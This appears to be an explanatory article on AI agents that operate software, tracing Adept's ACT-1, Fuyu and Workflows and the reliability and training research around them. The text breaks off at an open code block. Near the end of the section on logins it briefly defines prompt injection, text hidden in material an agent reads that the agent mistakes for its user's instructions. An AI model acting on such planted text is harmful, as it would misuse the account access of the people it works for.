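# AI agents that automate software tasks, from Adept to its successors

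## How a program can operate other programs

A computer-use agent combines an AI model with a surrounding program to carry out tasks by operating other software, either through the screen, mouse and keyboard or through the browser. A chatbot only returns text, so a clerk who asks one how to record a supplier's invoice gets instructions and still has to open the accounting software and follow them. A computer-use agent opens the software, fills in the form and presses Save.

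Much office work consists of moving information between unconnected programs. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast specialist in Brazil who had to log in to a laboratory's website, look up each patient and download each report by hand, because the laboratory's system did not exchange data with hers. Researchers from Google, OpenAI and DeepMind founded Adept in 2022 to build a model for this kind of work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer developers tools for building agents that do it.

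### Three ways to enter an invoice

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice as a PDF, and someone must enter its number, date, total and due date into the accounting software.

The oldest way to automate this is robotic process automation (RPA), in which software replays fixed, hand-written steps. According to *Robotic Process Automation Using Process Mining*, a 2022 literature review, developers usually record how a person does the job, then build a software robot that repeats it. For the invoice, the script would copy the text from a fixed position in the PDF, paste it into a field with a specific identifier and press Save. RPA needs a developer, a routine that seldom varies and screens that don't change. If the vendor renames the field, the script stops. A script can also keep running and do the wrong thing. One that Schulz and colleagues wrote for the laboratory website sometimes picked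 the largest frame on the page when the report was in another one.

An API is an interface through which one program sends commands to another without using the screen. In *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) give the example of creating a calendar entry, which takes one command through the API but a series of clicks and keystrokes on the screen. In Odoo, the business software on which *Anchor* (2026) builds a test for agents, an agent can reach the same orders and invoices by either route. An API connection needs a credential, a vendor that offers the right command and, if the data arrives as a PDF, another program to turn it into separate fields. *Surfer 2* (2025) works through the screen because vendors don't always offer the command an agent needs. Misleading field names cause errors that are harder to notice. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*,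 Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) report that the accounting and stock system ERPNext has a setting named "so_required" that works backwards, so switching it on lets invoices through without a sales order.

An agent that uses the screen needs a login and an instruction in plain language. Pop-up windows and redesigned pages can also disrupt it, and it works slowly. Two studies have compared such agents with fixed scripts. In *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025) had a UiPath script and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 copy the details of four invoices from a website into a file, ten times each. Schulz and colleagues had a script and an agent fetch reports for the same 69 patients, then repeated the test a week later.

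| Task | Measure | Fixed script | Screen agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Runs completed | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Invoices | Time per run | 20 s | 203 s |
| Invoices | Time to build | about 240 min | about 15 min |
| Medical reports | Time per patient | 16 s | 207 s |
| Medical reports | Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |
| Medical reports | Wanted reports found, first and second round | 100%, 100% | 93%, 100% |

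Both studies are small. The difference between ten and six completed runs is not statistically significant, and Schulz and colleagues used a cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite. Neither study gives much support to the usual argument for agents, that they cope with changing screens. The laboratory website did not change its layout during the test. Průcha and colleagues included a form whose fields moved every round, but the agent found the right fields and never finished, while the script completed all ten runs. The agent's clear advantage was that it took less time to set up, which matters most for jobs a firm does rarely.

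The choice between API and screen is closer. Bechard and colleagues gave the same models either a browser or a terminal (a text window for writing their own API commands) and tested them on 729 tasks across three business platforms. With Claude Opus 4.6, the browser agent completed 79.9% at $3.97 per task and the terminal agent 78.7% at $1.22. The researchers work for ServiceNow, which makes one of the three platforms, but they also report where the terminal agent does worse. For instance, ServiceNow's drag-and-drop workflow editor has no equivalent public API. Some newer agents combine the two approaches. *CUA-Master* (2026), for example, mixes clicks and typed commands within a single attempt.

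### The agent's cycle

*Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, writes the agent's choice at each step as

$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, for example "enter this invoice". The observation $o_t$ is what the agent receives about the software's state before step $t$, such as a screenshot or the page's code, and $m_t$ is what the agent has kept from earlier steps. The action $a_t$ is a single operation, like a click, a keystroke or a scroll. The sign $\sim$ means that the model, $\pi$, samples the action from a probability distribution, so the same screen can lead to different clicks on different attempts. The sequence of observations and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory.

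For the invoice, the cycle starts when the surrounding program takes a screenshot of the empty invoice form and sends it to the model. The model has already read the total from the PDF, so its next action is to click the Amount field. This requires grounding, which means finding the exact place on the screen that a description such as "the Amount field" refers to. The agent in *SCALECUA* (2026) gives positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, which the surrounding program converts to positions on the real screen of 1,280 by 800 pixels. A click at (500, 900) on the grid lands at pixel (640, 720).

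The model chooses an action, and a separate program carries it out. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, lists 17 operations that Claude can request, all of which the developer's program has to run. Actuation means turning a chosen action into events that the software accepts as a real click or keystroke, and it is harder than it sounds. Amazon AGI Lab's *What makes browser use hard for AI Agents?* explains that a person's click reaches a web page as a chain of events: hover, pointer movement, button down, button up, click. A page may respond to any of these events and may depend on their order. The lab's first version sent only the final click, which had no effect on some sites.

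After the action, the program captures the screen again and the model checks the result. In OpenAI's *Computer use* guide, the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting actions. In OpenAI's sample code for its current model, GPT-6 Astra, the model checks only after "a short group of actions", which saves time but can leave a wrong click unnoticed for a few steps. A success message can also be wrong. One of Bechard and colleagues' terminal agents sent a command to switch to another user's account and received the standard success code, but the switch had not happened. An agent entering an invoice should therefore compare the saved total with the PDF rather than rely on the word "Saved".

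### Page code and screenshots

Agents observe software mainly through page code or screenshots. Page code is the structured text behind a web page, or a similar list of controls that a desktop program makes available. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test on professional software, that list includes each control's name, its position and whether a user can operate it. An agent with such a list can pick the Save button by its identifier, while an agent with only a screenshot must work out where the button is. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) builds this difference into its tests.

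Page code omits anything that exists only as an image. If the supplier sends a scan, the code contains the image's file name but not the total. The code can also be very long, and the model has to process all of it. A screenshot includes the scan, but it shows only what fits in the window and leaves out the labels and control types that developers write into the code. To get some of the benefits of both, some systems draw numbered boxes over the controls in the screenshot and let the model pick one by number.

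*From Grounding to Planning* (Shlomov, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on 777 single steps from real websites, where the instruction named the element to use. GPT-4o found the right element 88.3% of the time with page code alone and 90.4% with the screenshot added. A version that relied on text recognition from the screenshot got 70.2%, but that figure is now a poor guide to what models can do with screenshots. A year later, Průcha and colleagues found that Claude, working from screenshots, consistently clicked in the right place. Crowded business screens are harder, and *EntWorld* (2026) reports that models struggled badly with them, though the ones it names, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

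### Describing a task, doing it once, doing it every time

Two gaps lie between a model that has learned about accounting software and one that a firm could leave to enter its invoices.

A model can describe a task that it cannot carry out, because listing the usual steps for entering an invoice is easier than choosing the next click on a particular page. When Shlomov and colleagues gave models only the overall goal and left them to choose the next step, accuracy was much lower than the researchers expected, even with just two elements to choose from. The program around the model can also fail. Průcha and colleagues' agent matched the data to the moving fields correctly, but after several actions the tool froze, and refreshing it erased the agent's record of what it had done.

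A model can also complete a task once but fail on other attempts. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured both success rate and reliability on OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks. If an agent runs each task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, its success rate is the average of $c/n$ over all tasks, which is the share it would be expected to complete with one attempt at each. Its reliability is the share of tasks it completes on every run, so that $c = n$. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times.

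In a separate experiment with three runs per task, the GPT-5 agent succeeded in 57.6% of runs and completed 45.4% of the tasks all three times. If every task had the same 57.6% chance of success, the agent would have completed only about 19% of them all three times. The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, and a firm can identify those tasks only by running them repeatedly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs for agents in finance, with more runs where mistakes are more serious.

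Randomness in the model explains only part of this. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed it, two of three smaller models became more reliable and the third became less so. Giving the agent a fixed written plan did not solve the problem either. Clearer instructions helped more. Once the researchers specified what counted as success, the GPT-5 agent completed 57.6% of the tasks all three times, up from 45.4%. But they took the missing details from the test's checking program, and users may not think to provide such details. For example, a clerk who types "enter this invoice" may not say whether the total should include tax. Many developers therefore choose a human-in-the-loop design, in which a person watches the agent or approves its actions while it works.

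### What a login gives the agent

To enter the invoice, the agent has to work inside somebody's account, where it can do most of what that person can. It can read past invoices, suppliers' bank details and perhaps the mailbox that the invoice came from. It can also create, change and delete records, and possibly approve payments. It acts under the person's name, because the website identifies a logged-in browser by its cookies, small pieces of stored data, regardless of who is clicking. Schulz and colleagues, with the doctor's permission, put her login details into the instructions that the model received and kept one session open for a whole batch of patients. An administrator's account gives an agent even more access. Bechard and colleagues' browser agent needed two clicks to start acting as another user. Agents that can also type system commands pose a further risk, since such commands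 are, according to *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), far more consequential and harder to undo than clicks.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its present task needs. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is easier with an API, where a firm can set permissions for each command separately, than on a screen designed for people. The accounting software will not catch every error either. According to *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), business software enforces some rules but leaves most of the business logic to the agent, so it might reject an invoice with no date but accept one under the wrong supplier. The invoice also comes from outside the firm, so it could contain a prompt injection, which is text that someone places in material the agent reads and that the agent mistakes for instructions from its user.

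### Web tasks before 2022

Early agents of this kind were trained on small web exercises. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) presented a platform on which agents completed web tasks with keyboard and mouse actions, using both the page's code and its pixels. Its MiniWoB tasks were tiny pages, each with one job, such as logging in, entering a date or booking a flight. The researchers trained agents by imitation of human demonstrations and by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error for a reward. They wrote that the gap between agents and humans "remains large", in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) identified one reason for the gap. A single mistake could ruin a whole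 sequence of actions, so an agent learning by trial and error rarely reached a reward to learn from. Researchers still use an extended version of the tasks, MiniWoB++, which is the easier of two browser tests in *LifeMem* (2026).

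## Adept's ACT-1 and the founders' argument

David Luan, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar started Adept in January 2022 to build agents for workplace software, such as Airtable and Photoshop, rather than for practice pages like MiniWoB's. Luan, the chief executive, had led Google's large-model program and, before that, engineering at OpenAI. Vaswani and Parmar came from Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, where they helped invent the Transformer in 2017. This neural network design is behind GPT-3 and most later language models. According to Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you*, the founding team included seven Google Brain alumni, and most of the team left Google near the end of 2021. Motamedi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Path to AGI*, counted nine people at the company, some from DeepMind. His firm, Greylock, co-led the $65 million funding round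 Adept announced in April 2022.

Parmar told Fortune that she left Google because it organised its AI research to improve existing products, not to create new kinds of product (Kahn, 2022, *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta*). At Adept, the same small team could do the research and build the product. Adept also gave a technical reason in its launch announcement, writing that while training larger and larger Transformers at Google, the three had found that models like GPT-3 could write well but could not take actions in software. Both explanations come from founders who were promoting a new company, and neither account includes Google's side.

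The founders expected to move quickly. Parmar spoke of having a basic product with customers within months, and Vaswani told Tech Brew that he wanted the models to reliably use a very large set of tools within three or four years. Neowin's *Amazon poaches co-founders from agentic AI firm Adept* reported that Amazon later hired Adept's leader and part of the team.

### What Adept showed in September 2022

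Adept presented its first model in a blog post with a handful of short videos. The post, *ACT-1* (2022), describes the Action Transformer, or ACT-1, as a large Transformer that Adept had trained to use digital tools, most recently a web browser. A Chrome extension connected the model to the page. The model received a custom "rendering" of the visible part of the page, which Adept meant to work across websites. It could scroll and act on the page's elements, for example by clicking a button or typing into a box.

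This design makes grounding easier, since the model picks from a set of elements. Adept did not explain what the rendering contained, so it might have been a simplified version of the page's code, an image or a mix of the two.

The best-known video shows a house search on the property site Redfin. As The Decoder's *Startup Adept shows off universal AI software control via text input* recounts, the user asked for a home in Houston for a family of four, with a budget of $600,000. Adept published no log of the model's steps, but on a typical property site the search would run roughly like this:

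1. The extension renders the home page and sends it to the model with the request. The request names no button or box, so the model has to work out that the search starts in the location box.
2. The model clicks the box, types "Houston" and submits. The site loads a page of listings, and the extension renders the new page.
3. The model opens the price filter and enters $600,000 as the maximum. The user gave this number, so it is easy to check.
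4. The model opens the bedroom filter. The user gave no number of bedrooms, so the model has to turn "a family of four" into one. Three would be a reasonable guess, and so would four.
5. The site shows the listings that match. The model has to recognise that it has finished and stop.

A mistake at step 2 would ruin every later step, while a poor guess at step 4 would produce a plausible list that omits some suitable houses. The Algorithmic Bridge's *ACT-1*, a newsletter article from the time of the launch, criticised the demonstration on similar grounds. The user wants a house for some purpose, but the model receives only what the user typed about that purpose. A human assistant might ask about schools or the journey to work. Adept wrote that it expected later versions to ask for clarification.

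Other videos show ACT-1 completing a task in the sales database Salesforce that would ordinarily take more than ten clicks, and adding a column to a spreadsheet. In another, it looks for a refrigerator under $1,000 on the classifieds site Craigslist and contacts the seller through Gmail.

Adept didn't disclose its success rate on any of these tasks, the model's size, its training data or the number of attempts behind each recording. It said it had sped up the videos, but not by how much, so a viewer can't tell how long the house search took. A recording of one success is compatible with almost any success rate. An agent that succeeded one time in ten would need ten attempts on average to produce one.

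Adept promised more detail in an "upcoming technical post." Six months later, its *Announcing our Series B* (2023) reported $350 million in new funding, and the posts listed on the same page included no technical account of ACT-1. Adept later announced other models, such as Fuyu-8B, but its announcements up to May 2024 include no such account either.

### Learning from demonstrations

Adept outlined its training plans to Tech Brew. It would use reinforcement learning together with material that teaches people to use software, such as videos, message boards and tutorials, and then improve the models with feedback from users. The best full account of how researchers trained such an agent in 2022 is a DeepMind study from February of that year, *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022), which used the 104 small tasks of MiniWoB++. Its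 results are now dated, and they describe DeepMind's agent rather than Adept's.

Their method starts with people. A person does the task while the computer records what was on the screen and what the person did, and the model then learns to predict the person's action from the observation. Researchers call this behavioural cloning, or imitation learning. In the notation of the agent's cycle, training reduces the quantity

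$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t^* \mid g, o_t, m_t)$$

where $a_t^*$ is the action that the person took at step $t$. If the model gave that action a probability of 90%, the step adds about 0.1 to the total. If it gave the action only 10%, the step adds 2.3. Training therefore pushes the model towards whatever the demonstrators did in the same situation.

Humphreys and colleagues paid 77 people to record more than 2.4 million demonstrations over about 6,300 hours, or roughly 23,000 demonstrations per task at about nine seconds each. They removed the roughly 5% of attempts that failed. The agent received a 165 by 220 pixel image of the page, the page's code and the instruction. It output one of ten types of action and, where needed, a position on a 51 by 51 grid or a key to press. For typing, the environment supplied the pieces of text the task called for, so the agent only had to choose one.

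The researchers trained the agent on the demonstrations and by reinforcement learning at the same time, giving the two equal weight. Across all 104 tasks its average score matched that of the human participants. The scores on single tasks vary far more (1.00 is perfect):

| Task | People | Full agent | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a button | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Choose a date | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
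| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Copy and paste | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Find and delete a file in a terminal | 0.88 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Moving items | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

Imitation alone was nearly enough for a single click but useless for booking a flight, probably because small errors accumulate. Once the agent clicks something no demonstrator clicked, it faces a page its training data doesn't cover. Reinforcement learning lets the agent practise from the situations its own mistakes create. But reinforcement learning alone also did much worse than combining it with imitation, in line with what Liu and colleagues had found in 2018.

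People scored 0.18 on the moving items, probably because of network delay. This lowered the human average slightly and made the agent look better by comparison. The researchers also trained only one agent for each condition, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

The amount of data made a large difference. Shi and colleagues had tried the same combination in 2017 with 17 hours of recordings, and their imitation-only agents solved just 5% more tasks than random clicking. When Humphreys and colleagues cut their data to a thousandth, about six hours, adding demonstrations gave no significant benefit over reinforcement learning alone. Performance rose steadily from there to the full set. Training one agent on all the tasks was far more efficient than training a separate agent for each, which suggests that what it learned on one page helped on others.

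Two further experiments bear on ACT-1's design. Removing the page code cut performance by 75%, while removing the image did much less damage. The agent relied mostly on a tidy list of page elements, and the researchers warned that software in general does not provide one. They also had the agent act directly on page elements, much as ACT-1 did, instead of using a mouse and keyboard. That version could not drag objects, highlight text or click a particular spot in a drawing. If ACT-1 had the same limits, it could have used Redfin's filters but not drawn a search area on a map. The comparison is slightly unfair to element-based actions because the demonstrators had used a mouse.

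None of this gives an estimate of ACT-1's success rate, because a nine-second exercise whose success a program can check is very different from work in a sales database with years of customer records. The study does show how much human work competence required, even on tiny pages.

Later projects have looked for cheaper demonstrations. *ComputerRL* (2025) still begins with imitation, but it collects trajectories from several AI models because paying people to record them costs too much. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) uses the kind of source that Adept named in 2022, converting 39,000 tutorial videos into about 1.52 million training steps by inferring the clicks and keystrokes in each video. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) still uses human recordings, drawing on 22,625 tasks that people demonstrated on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. That is about a hundredth of DeepMind's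 count, but the tasks are real desktop and web workflows rather than practice pages.

### Learning from feedback

A model trained on demonstrations learns to do what people did. It can also learn from feedback on which of its own results people prefer, and Vaswani told Kahn that Adept's software would learn this way too. OpenAI had published a detailed example of training with both methods in December 2021. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser in which it could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person chose the better of two answers to the same question.

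From the comparisons they trained a second model, a reward model, to give each answer a score $r$. The scores are scaled so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

People are equally likely to choose either of two answers with equal scores, and they would choose an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to those of the model trained on demonstrations alone 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues concluded that feedback was essential, since a model trained only to imitate people would not be expected to outperform them.

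This method is harder to apply to an agent with a Gmail account. WebGPT could discard 63 answers and waste only computing time. An agent can't send a seller 64 emails and then choose the best, because the seller will already have received them all. It has to practise where mistakes do no harm, or someone has to judge each action before the agent takes it.

Adept's post also blurs the difference between correcting a model during a conversation and training it further. In the spreadsheet video, according to The Decoder, ACT-1 filled a column incorrectly, then fixed it after the user typed a hint about the right function. Adept called the model "highly coachable" and wrote that it became more useful with each interaction. A hint can change what a model does for the rest of a conversation without changing the model itself. Other users would benefit from the correction only if the model were trained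 further, and Adept did not explain whether it had been.

### The "safest path" claim

Feedback was also central to the founders' case for safety. In Adept's founding post of April 2022, which New Savanna's *I called it. Adept intends to make it so* (2022) quotes at length, they called the company's product "the most practical and safest path to general intelligence". They used "general intelligence" to mean a system that can do whatever a person can do at a computer. They gave two reasons for the safety claim. First, problems of bias would be easier to reduce because Adept's models were only an interface to existing software, which made them much narrower in scope than giant models that generate language or make decisions on their own. Second, the product would let the company learn people's preferences and use human feedback at every step.

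The practical half of the claim is plausible. Humphreys and colleagues made a similar case for working on computer control. They argued that because nearly everything involved is already digital, it is easier to collect data and run many copies of an agent at once than in a field like robotics. Daily use of a product would also generate feedback.

The argument from narrow scope also has some merit. Parmar told Tech Brew that people repeat many of the same actions in existing tools, which makes the expected result easier to define and measure. An invoice total is either right or wrong, for example, whereas an open question has no single correct reply. But Adept also planned to train its model on every software tool, API and web application in existence. Such a model would be narrow only in that it works through other programs, and its abilities would be as broad as theirs.

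A model that clicks buttons produces less free text, so it has fewer chances to write something offensive, but its actions can still be biased. One of the tools the founding post lists is an applicant tracking system (ATS), which firms use to sort job applications. A biased choice there could deny someone an interview.

Letting a model act also removes a safeguard, because a person can usually check text before using it. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that make a system more of an agent. One is "directness of impact", the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between. The others are how much it decides for itself about the means to a goal, how strongly it pursues a measurable objective and how far ahead it plans. They argue that as these characteristics increase, especially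 in combination, harms become more likely to reach people nobody had considered. In the refrigerator video, the user supplied a goal and a price limit, and ACT-1 chose a listing and wrote to a stranger. If a chatbot had drafted that message and offered too much money, the user could have caught the error before sending it, but when the agent sends the message itself, the seller may be the first person to read it.

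The founders would answer this by pointing to human feedback, and their design did have an advantage here. An agent that works in ordinary software shows its steps on the screen, in a form that people already know how to read. A user who sees the pointer moving toward "Delete" can object without understanding neural networks. Kahn describes an early Adept demonstration in which the exchange worked as intended. The user asked for a bar chart of countries by population, saw that it was too crowded, asked for the six largest countries and then complained that the labels were hard to read. The software fixed each problem in turn.

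Overlapping labels are a visible and harmless error, but a wrong population figure would have looked just like a right one. Adept advertised that ACT-1 could help people do things they did not know how to do, and The Algorithmic Bridge objected that such users have no good way to judge the result. They can either trust it blindly or check it by doing the work themselves, which defeats the purpose. The objection is somewhat too pessimistic, since checking the work is often easier than doing it. A person who can't write a spreadsheet formula can still add up three rows by hand, though few people will do that for every column.

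Supervision also takes time, and Adept was selling a way to save time. Typing one sentence instead of making ten clicks in Salesforce saves a lot of time if the user can look away, but much less if the user has to watch every click. Feedback after the agent has sent an email may improve its next attempt, but only a check before sending protects the recipient.

The founders' premises support a weaker conclusion than the one they drew. An agent that does a few well-defined tasks, under a user who can recognise mistakes and approves the irreversible steps, is probably safer than the same model acting alone. That doesn't make it the safest path to general intelligence, because both protections weaken as the model learns more tools and people watch it less closely after seeing fewer mistakes. Parmar was more careful when she told Tech Brew that Adept's foundation was "inherently safer to begin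 with", since that describes only the starting point.

Adept conceded part of this in the ACT-1 post, acknowledging that such systems could cause harm if people misused them or if they did not match their users' preferences. It promised to address the mismatch with large-scale human feedback and repeated evaluation of how well its models satisfied users. It promised to address misuse with "a combination of machine learning techniques and careful, staged deployment", but it did not describe the techniques or specify a test that a model would have to pass before the next stage. Measuring user satisfaction also leaves out everyone else affected by the agent's actions, such as the refrigerator's seller, who might be misled by an email that pleases the buyer.

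## Adept's Workflows and the problem of reliability

In November 2023, fourteen months after the ACT-1 videos, Adept began letting outside users try its technology. Its first released tool, Workflows, let people automate tasks on websites by describing the steps in plain language. Adept (2023) explained that it had come to focus on tasks specific to one person or company, because even a common job such as adding a sales lead to a customer database differs greatly between firms. It now saw the basic skill of an AI assistant as learning such a task quickly from a user and then running it reliably.

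One successful house search can impress someone watching a video, but an invoice workflow has to work on nearly every invoice, which is harder to show. To improve reliability, Adept gave the model a picture of the screen instead of a set of page elements and let users set some of the steps in advance.

### From page elements to pixels

Workflows used a model from the Fuyu family, which takes in the screen as an image. In October 2023, Adept released Fuyu-8B, which it described as a smaller version of the model that powered its product.

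Most models that accept both images and text combine a language model with an image encoder. The encoder, usually trained beforehand on captioned pictures, turns the image into a compact numerical description for the language model to use. Fuyu has no image encoder. According to Adept's *Fuyu-8B Model Card*, it cuts the image into small patches and feeds them straight into the first layer of the language model.

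A language model handles text by turning each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it looks up in a table. No table could list every possible patch of a screen, so Fuyu calculates the embedding instead:

$$e = Wx$$

Here $x$ contains the patch's pixel values, $W$ is a grid of numbers that the model learned in training, and $e$ is a list of the same length as a text embedding. The model then processes patches and words the same way.

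Suppose each patch is 40 by 40 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, $x$ contains 4,800 numbers, and a screenshot of 1,280 by 800 pixels becomes 20 rows of 32 patches. The model receives all 640 patches in reading order, with a newline marker at the end of each row. Without the markers, the model could not distinguish this screen from a tall one with 32 rows of 20 patches, which also has 640.

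Fuyu's design suits screenshots, which contain small details in unpredictable places. Shrinking an image to a quarter of its size can make the total on an invoice unreadable, while a dog in a photograph would still be recognizable. Fuyu accepts images of any size and shape, so developers don't have to shrink or crop the screen. *Building and better understanding vision-language models*, a 2024 review of such models, adds that the design doesn't depend on somebody else's encoder and keeps all the information in the original image. An encoder produces the same description whatever the user asks, even though pressing Save and copying the total depend on different parts of the picture.

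The design also had drawbacks. On VQAv2, a standard test of questions about images, Fuyu-8B scored 74.2 and the slightly larger Qwen-VL scored 79.5, though Fuyu-8B did better on diagrams, with 64.5 against 62.3. The 2024 review judged its results significantly lower than those of the best models of similar size. Adept had already said that such tests were not the model's focus. *PaliGemma* (2024) reported that its own model also performed much worse without an encoder, but the comparison was uneven, because the encoder had already been trained on 40 billion pairs of images and text, while the version without one was trained on at most a billion. The paper also pointed out that Adept had published no training details and no experiments that isolated the effect of the design, so nobody outside the company could say whether it made a better agent. Other developers have since taken up the idea.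 *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (Ogata and Nakashima, 2026) lists several successors, including Gemma 4, which handles both images and audio without an encoder.

### ACT-2 and Workflows

Adept made ACT-2 by further training a Fuyu model to understand interfaces, read office data and take actions. It took the screen as pixels and produced coordinates and keystrokes. Adept gave the example of Bing Maps, an online map drawn on a single surface with no separate element for a road or a town. A model that produces coordinates can click anywhere on it.

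Adept also gave up the help of the page code, which Humphreys and colleagues' agent had mainly relied on. Such help still made a large difference in 2026, at least for small models. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle individual parts of an interface, ran four agents on 278 tasks, once with screenshots alone and once with a richer set of browser tools. All four did better with the tools. GPT-5 mini completed 86.7% of the tasks with them and 52.5% with screenshots alone. Working from pixels let Adept's agent reach more software but probably led to more mistakes on ordinary web pages.

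A workflow was a series of actions such as "click" and "type". If the agent lacked information, it asked the user. In one of Adept's examples, the agent opens invoices attached to emails, extracts their numbers and totals, and enters them into accounts payable software. In others, it moves a job candidate to the next interview round, copies details from insurance claims into forms, or creates discount codes in Shopify. Adept warned that the tool often needed careful prompting and that some sites worked better than others.

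### How small errors add up

Entering one invoice might take 20 steps. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and success at one step has no effect on the chances at the next, the probability of completing all $n$ steps is

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would complete only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of its 20-step tasks. To complete 95% of them, it would need to get about 99.74% of its steps right, or roughly one error in 390 steps instead of one in 20.

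Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a chosen level $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. At 99% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of 69 steps, and at 99.9%, on one of 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement in a test of single steps, but it lets the agent handle tasks ten times longer. Small gains in accuracy can therefore be very valuable to a company like Adept.

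The formula assumes that any error ruins the task, but an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and try again. Suppose it notices a fraction $d$ of its errors and retries each of those steps once, with the same chance of success as before. The success rate per step becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,d\,p$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $d = 0.8$, the probability that a step succeeds is $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.988$. The agent now completes about 79% of its 20-step tasks, more than twice as many as before, with the same underlying model.

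| Checking and retries | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Notices 80% of errors, one retry | 98.8% | 79% |
| Notices 80% of errors, unlimited retries | 98.96% | 81% |
| Notices every error, one retry | 99.75% | 95% |

Unlimited retries add only two percentage points, because the agent can't retry an error it hasn't noticed. Noticing the remaining fifth of errors would add far more. The calculation is optimistic in assuming that every step can be undone. An agent that emails the wrong supplier may be unable to take the email back, even if it notices the mistake at once.

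### Where independence fails

*The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey of agents on long tasks, says that assuming errors are independent gives a useful baseline for comparison, but that experiments have not confirmed this assumption as a law. It reports that long attempts tend to either go well or go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. This pattern could have several causes.

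Difficult steps cluster in particular tasks. If half of a firm's workflows run on simple pages, where the agent gets 99.9% of steps right, and half run on awkward ones, where it gets 90.1% right, the average is still 95%. But over 20 steps the agent completes 98% of the simple workflows and 12% of the awkward ones. Its overall success rate is 55%, well above the 36% that the formula gives for the average. A supplier that offered only the simple workflows could honestly report a 98% success rate.

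Mistakes also affect later steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how later steps depend on earlier ones while the options for recovery shrink. If the agent opens the wrong supplier's record at step 3, it can perform the other 17 steps perfectly and still alter the wrong accounts.

Sinha and colleagues found that models can also become less accurate as a task goes on, even when it involves no screen. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total correct for 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the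 less accurate the model was at turn 100. Even with no mistakes in the record, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, which the researchers attribute to the length of the text.

A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may continue the pattern of its past mistakes. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps of adding numbers from a list in a single turn. A constant error rate describes such models more accurately than it would have described the models of 2023, although adding numbers from a list is much simpler than operating accounting software.

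Retries are not independent either. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions will probably misunderstand them again. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allowed their GPT-5 agent up to five retries of a whole task and told it only that it had failed. Its success rate rose from 57.6% to 64.5%. With an independent 57.6% chance on each attempt, it would have completed more than 99% of the tasks within six attempts. When a simulated user also explained what was wrong, the rate rose to 73.0%.

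There is also no single figure, such as 80%, for the share of errors an agent notices. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test that takes place in a survival game, most agents eventually recovered when the game reported an explicit error, but they tended to leave out steps when nothing prompted them. A similar difference would matter in an office. If an agent types 1,580 instead of 1,850, the accounting software saves the invoice as usual and the agent gets no error message.

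### One task written three ways

Adept tried to reduce errors by letting the author of a workflow decide how many choices to leave to the model. Authors did this with Adept Workflow Language (AWL), which Adept presented in its August 2024 post *Building Powerful Agents with Adept*. The language was already in use when Workflows opened. Adept's help page *Tips for the Advanced Editor* includes a screenshot from November 3, 2023. The page describes AWL as a restricted form of JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, which runs in the user's browser.

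The August post shows one task in three versions, from fixed commands to plain language. The same can be done for a firm that wants to remind a customer about the invoice with the oldest due date. In the most tightly controlled version, the author lists every action:

```
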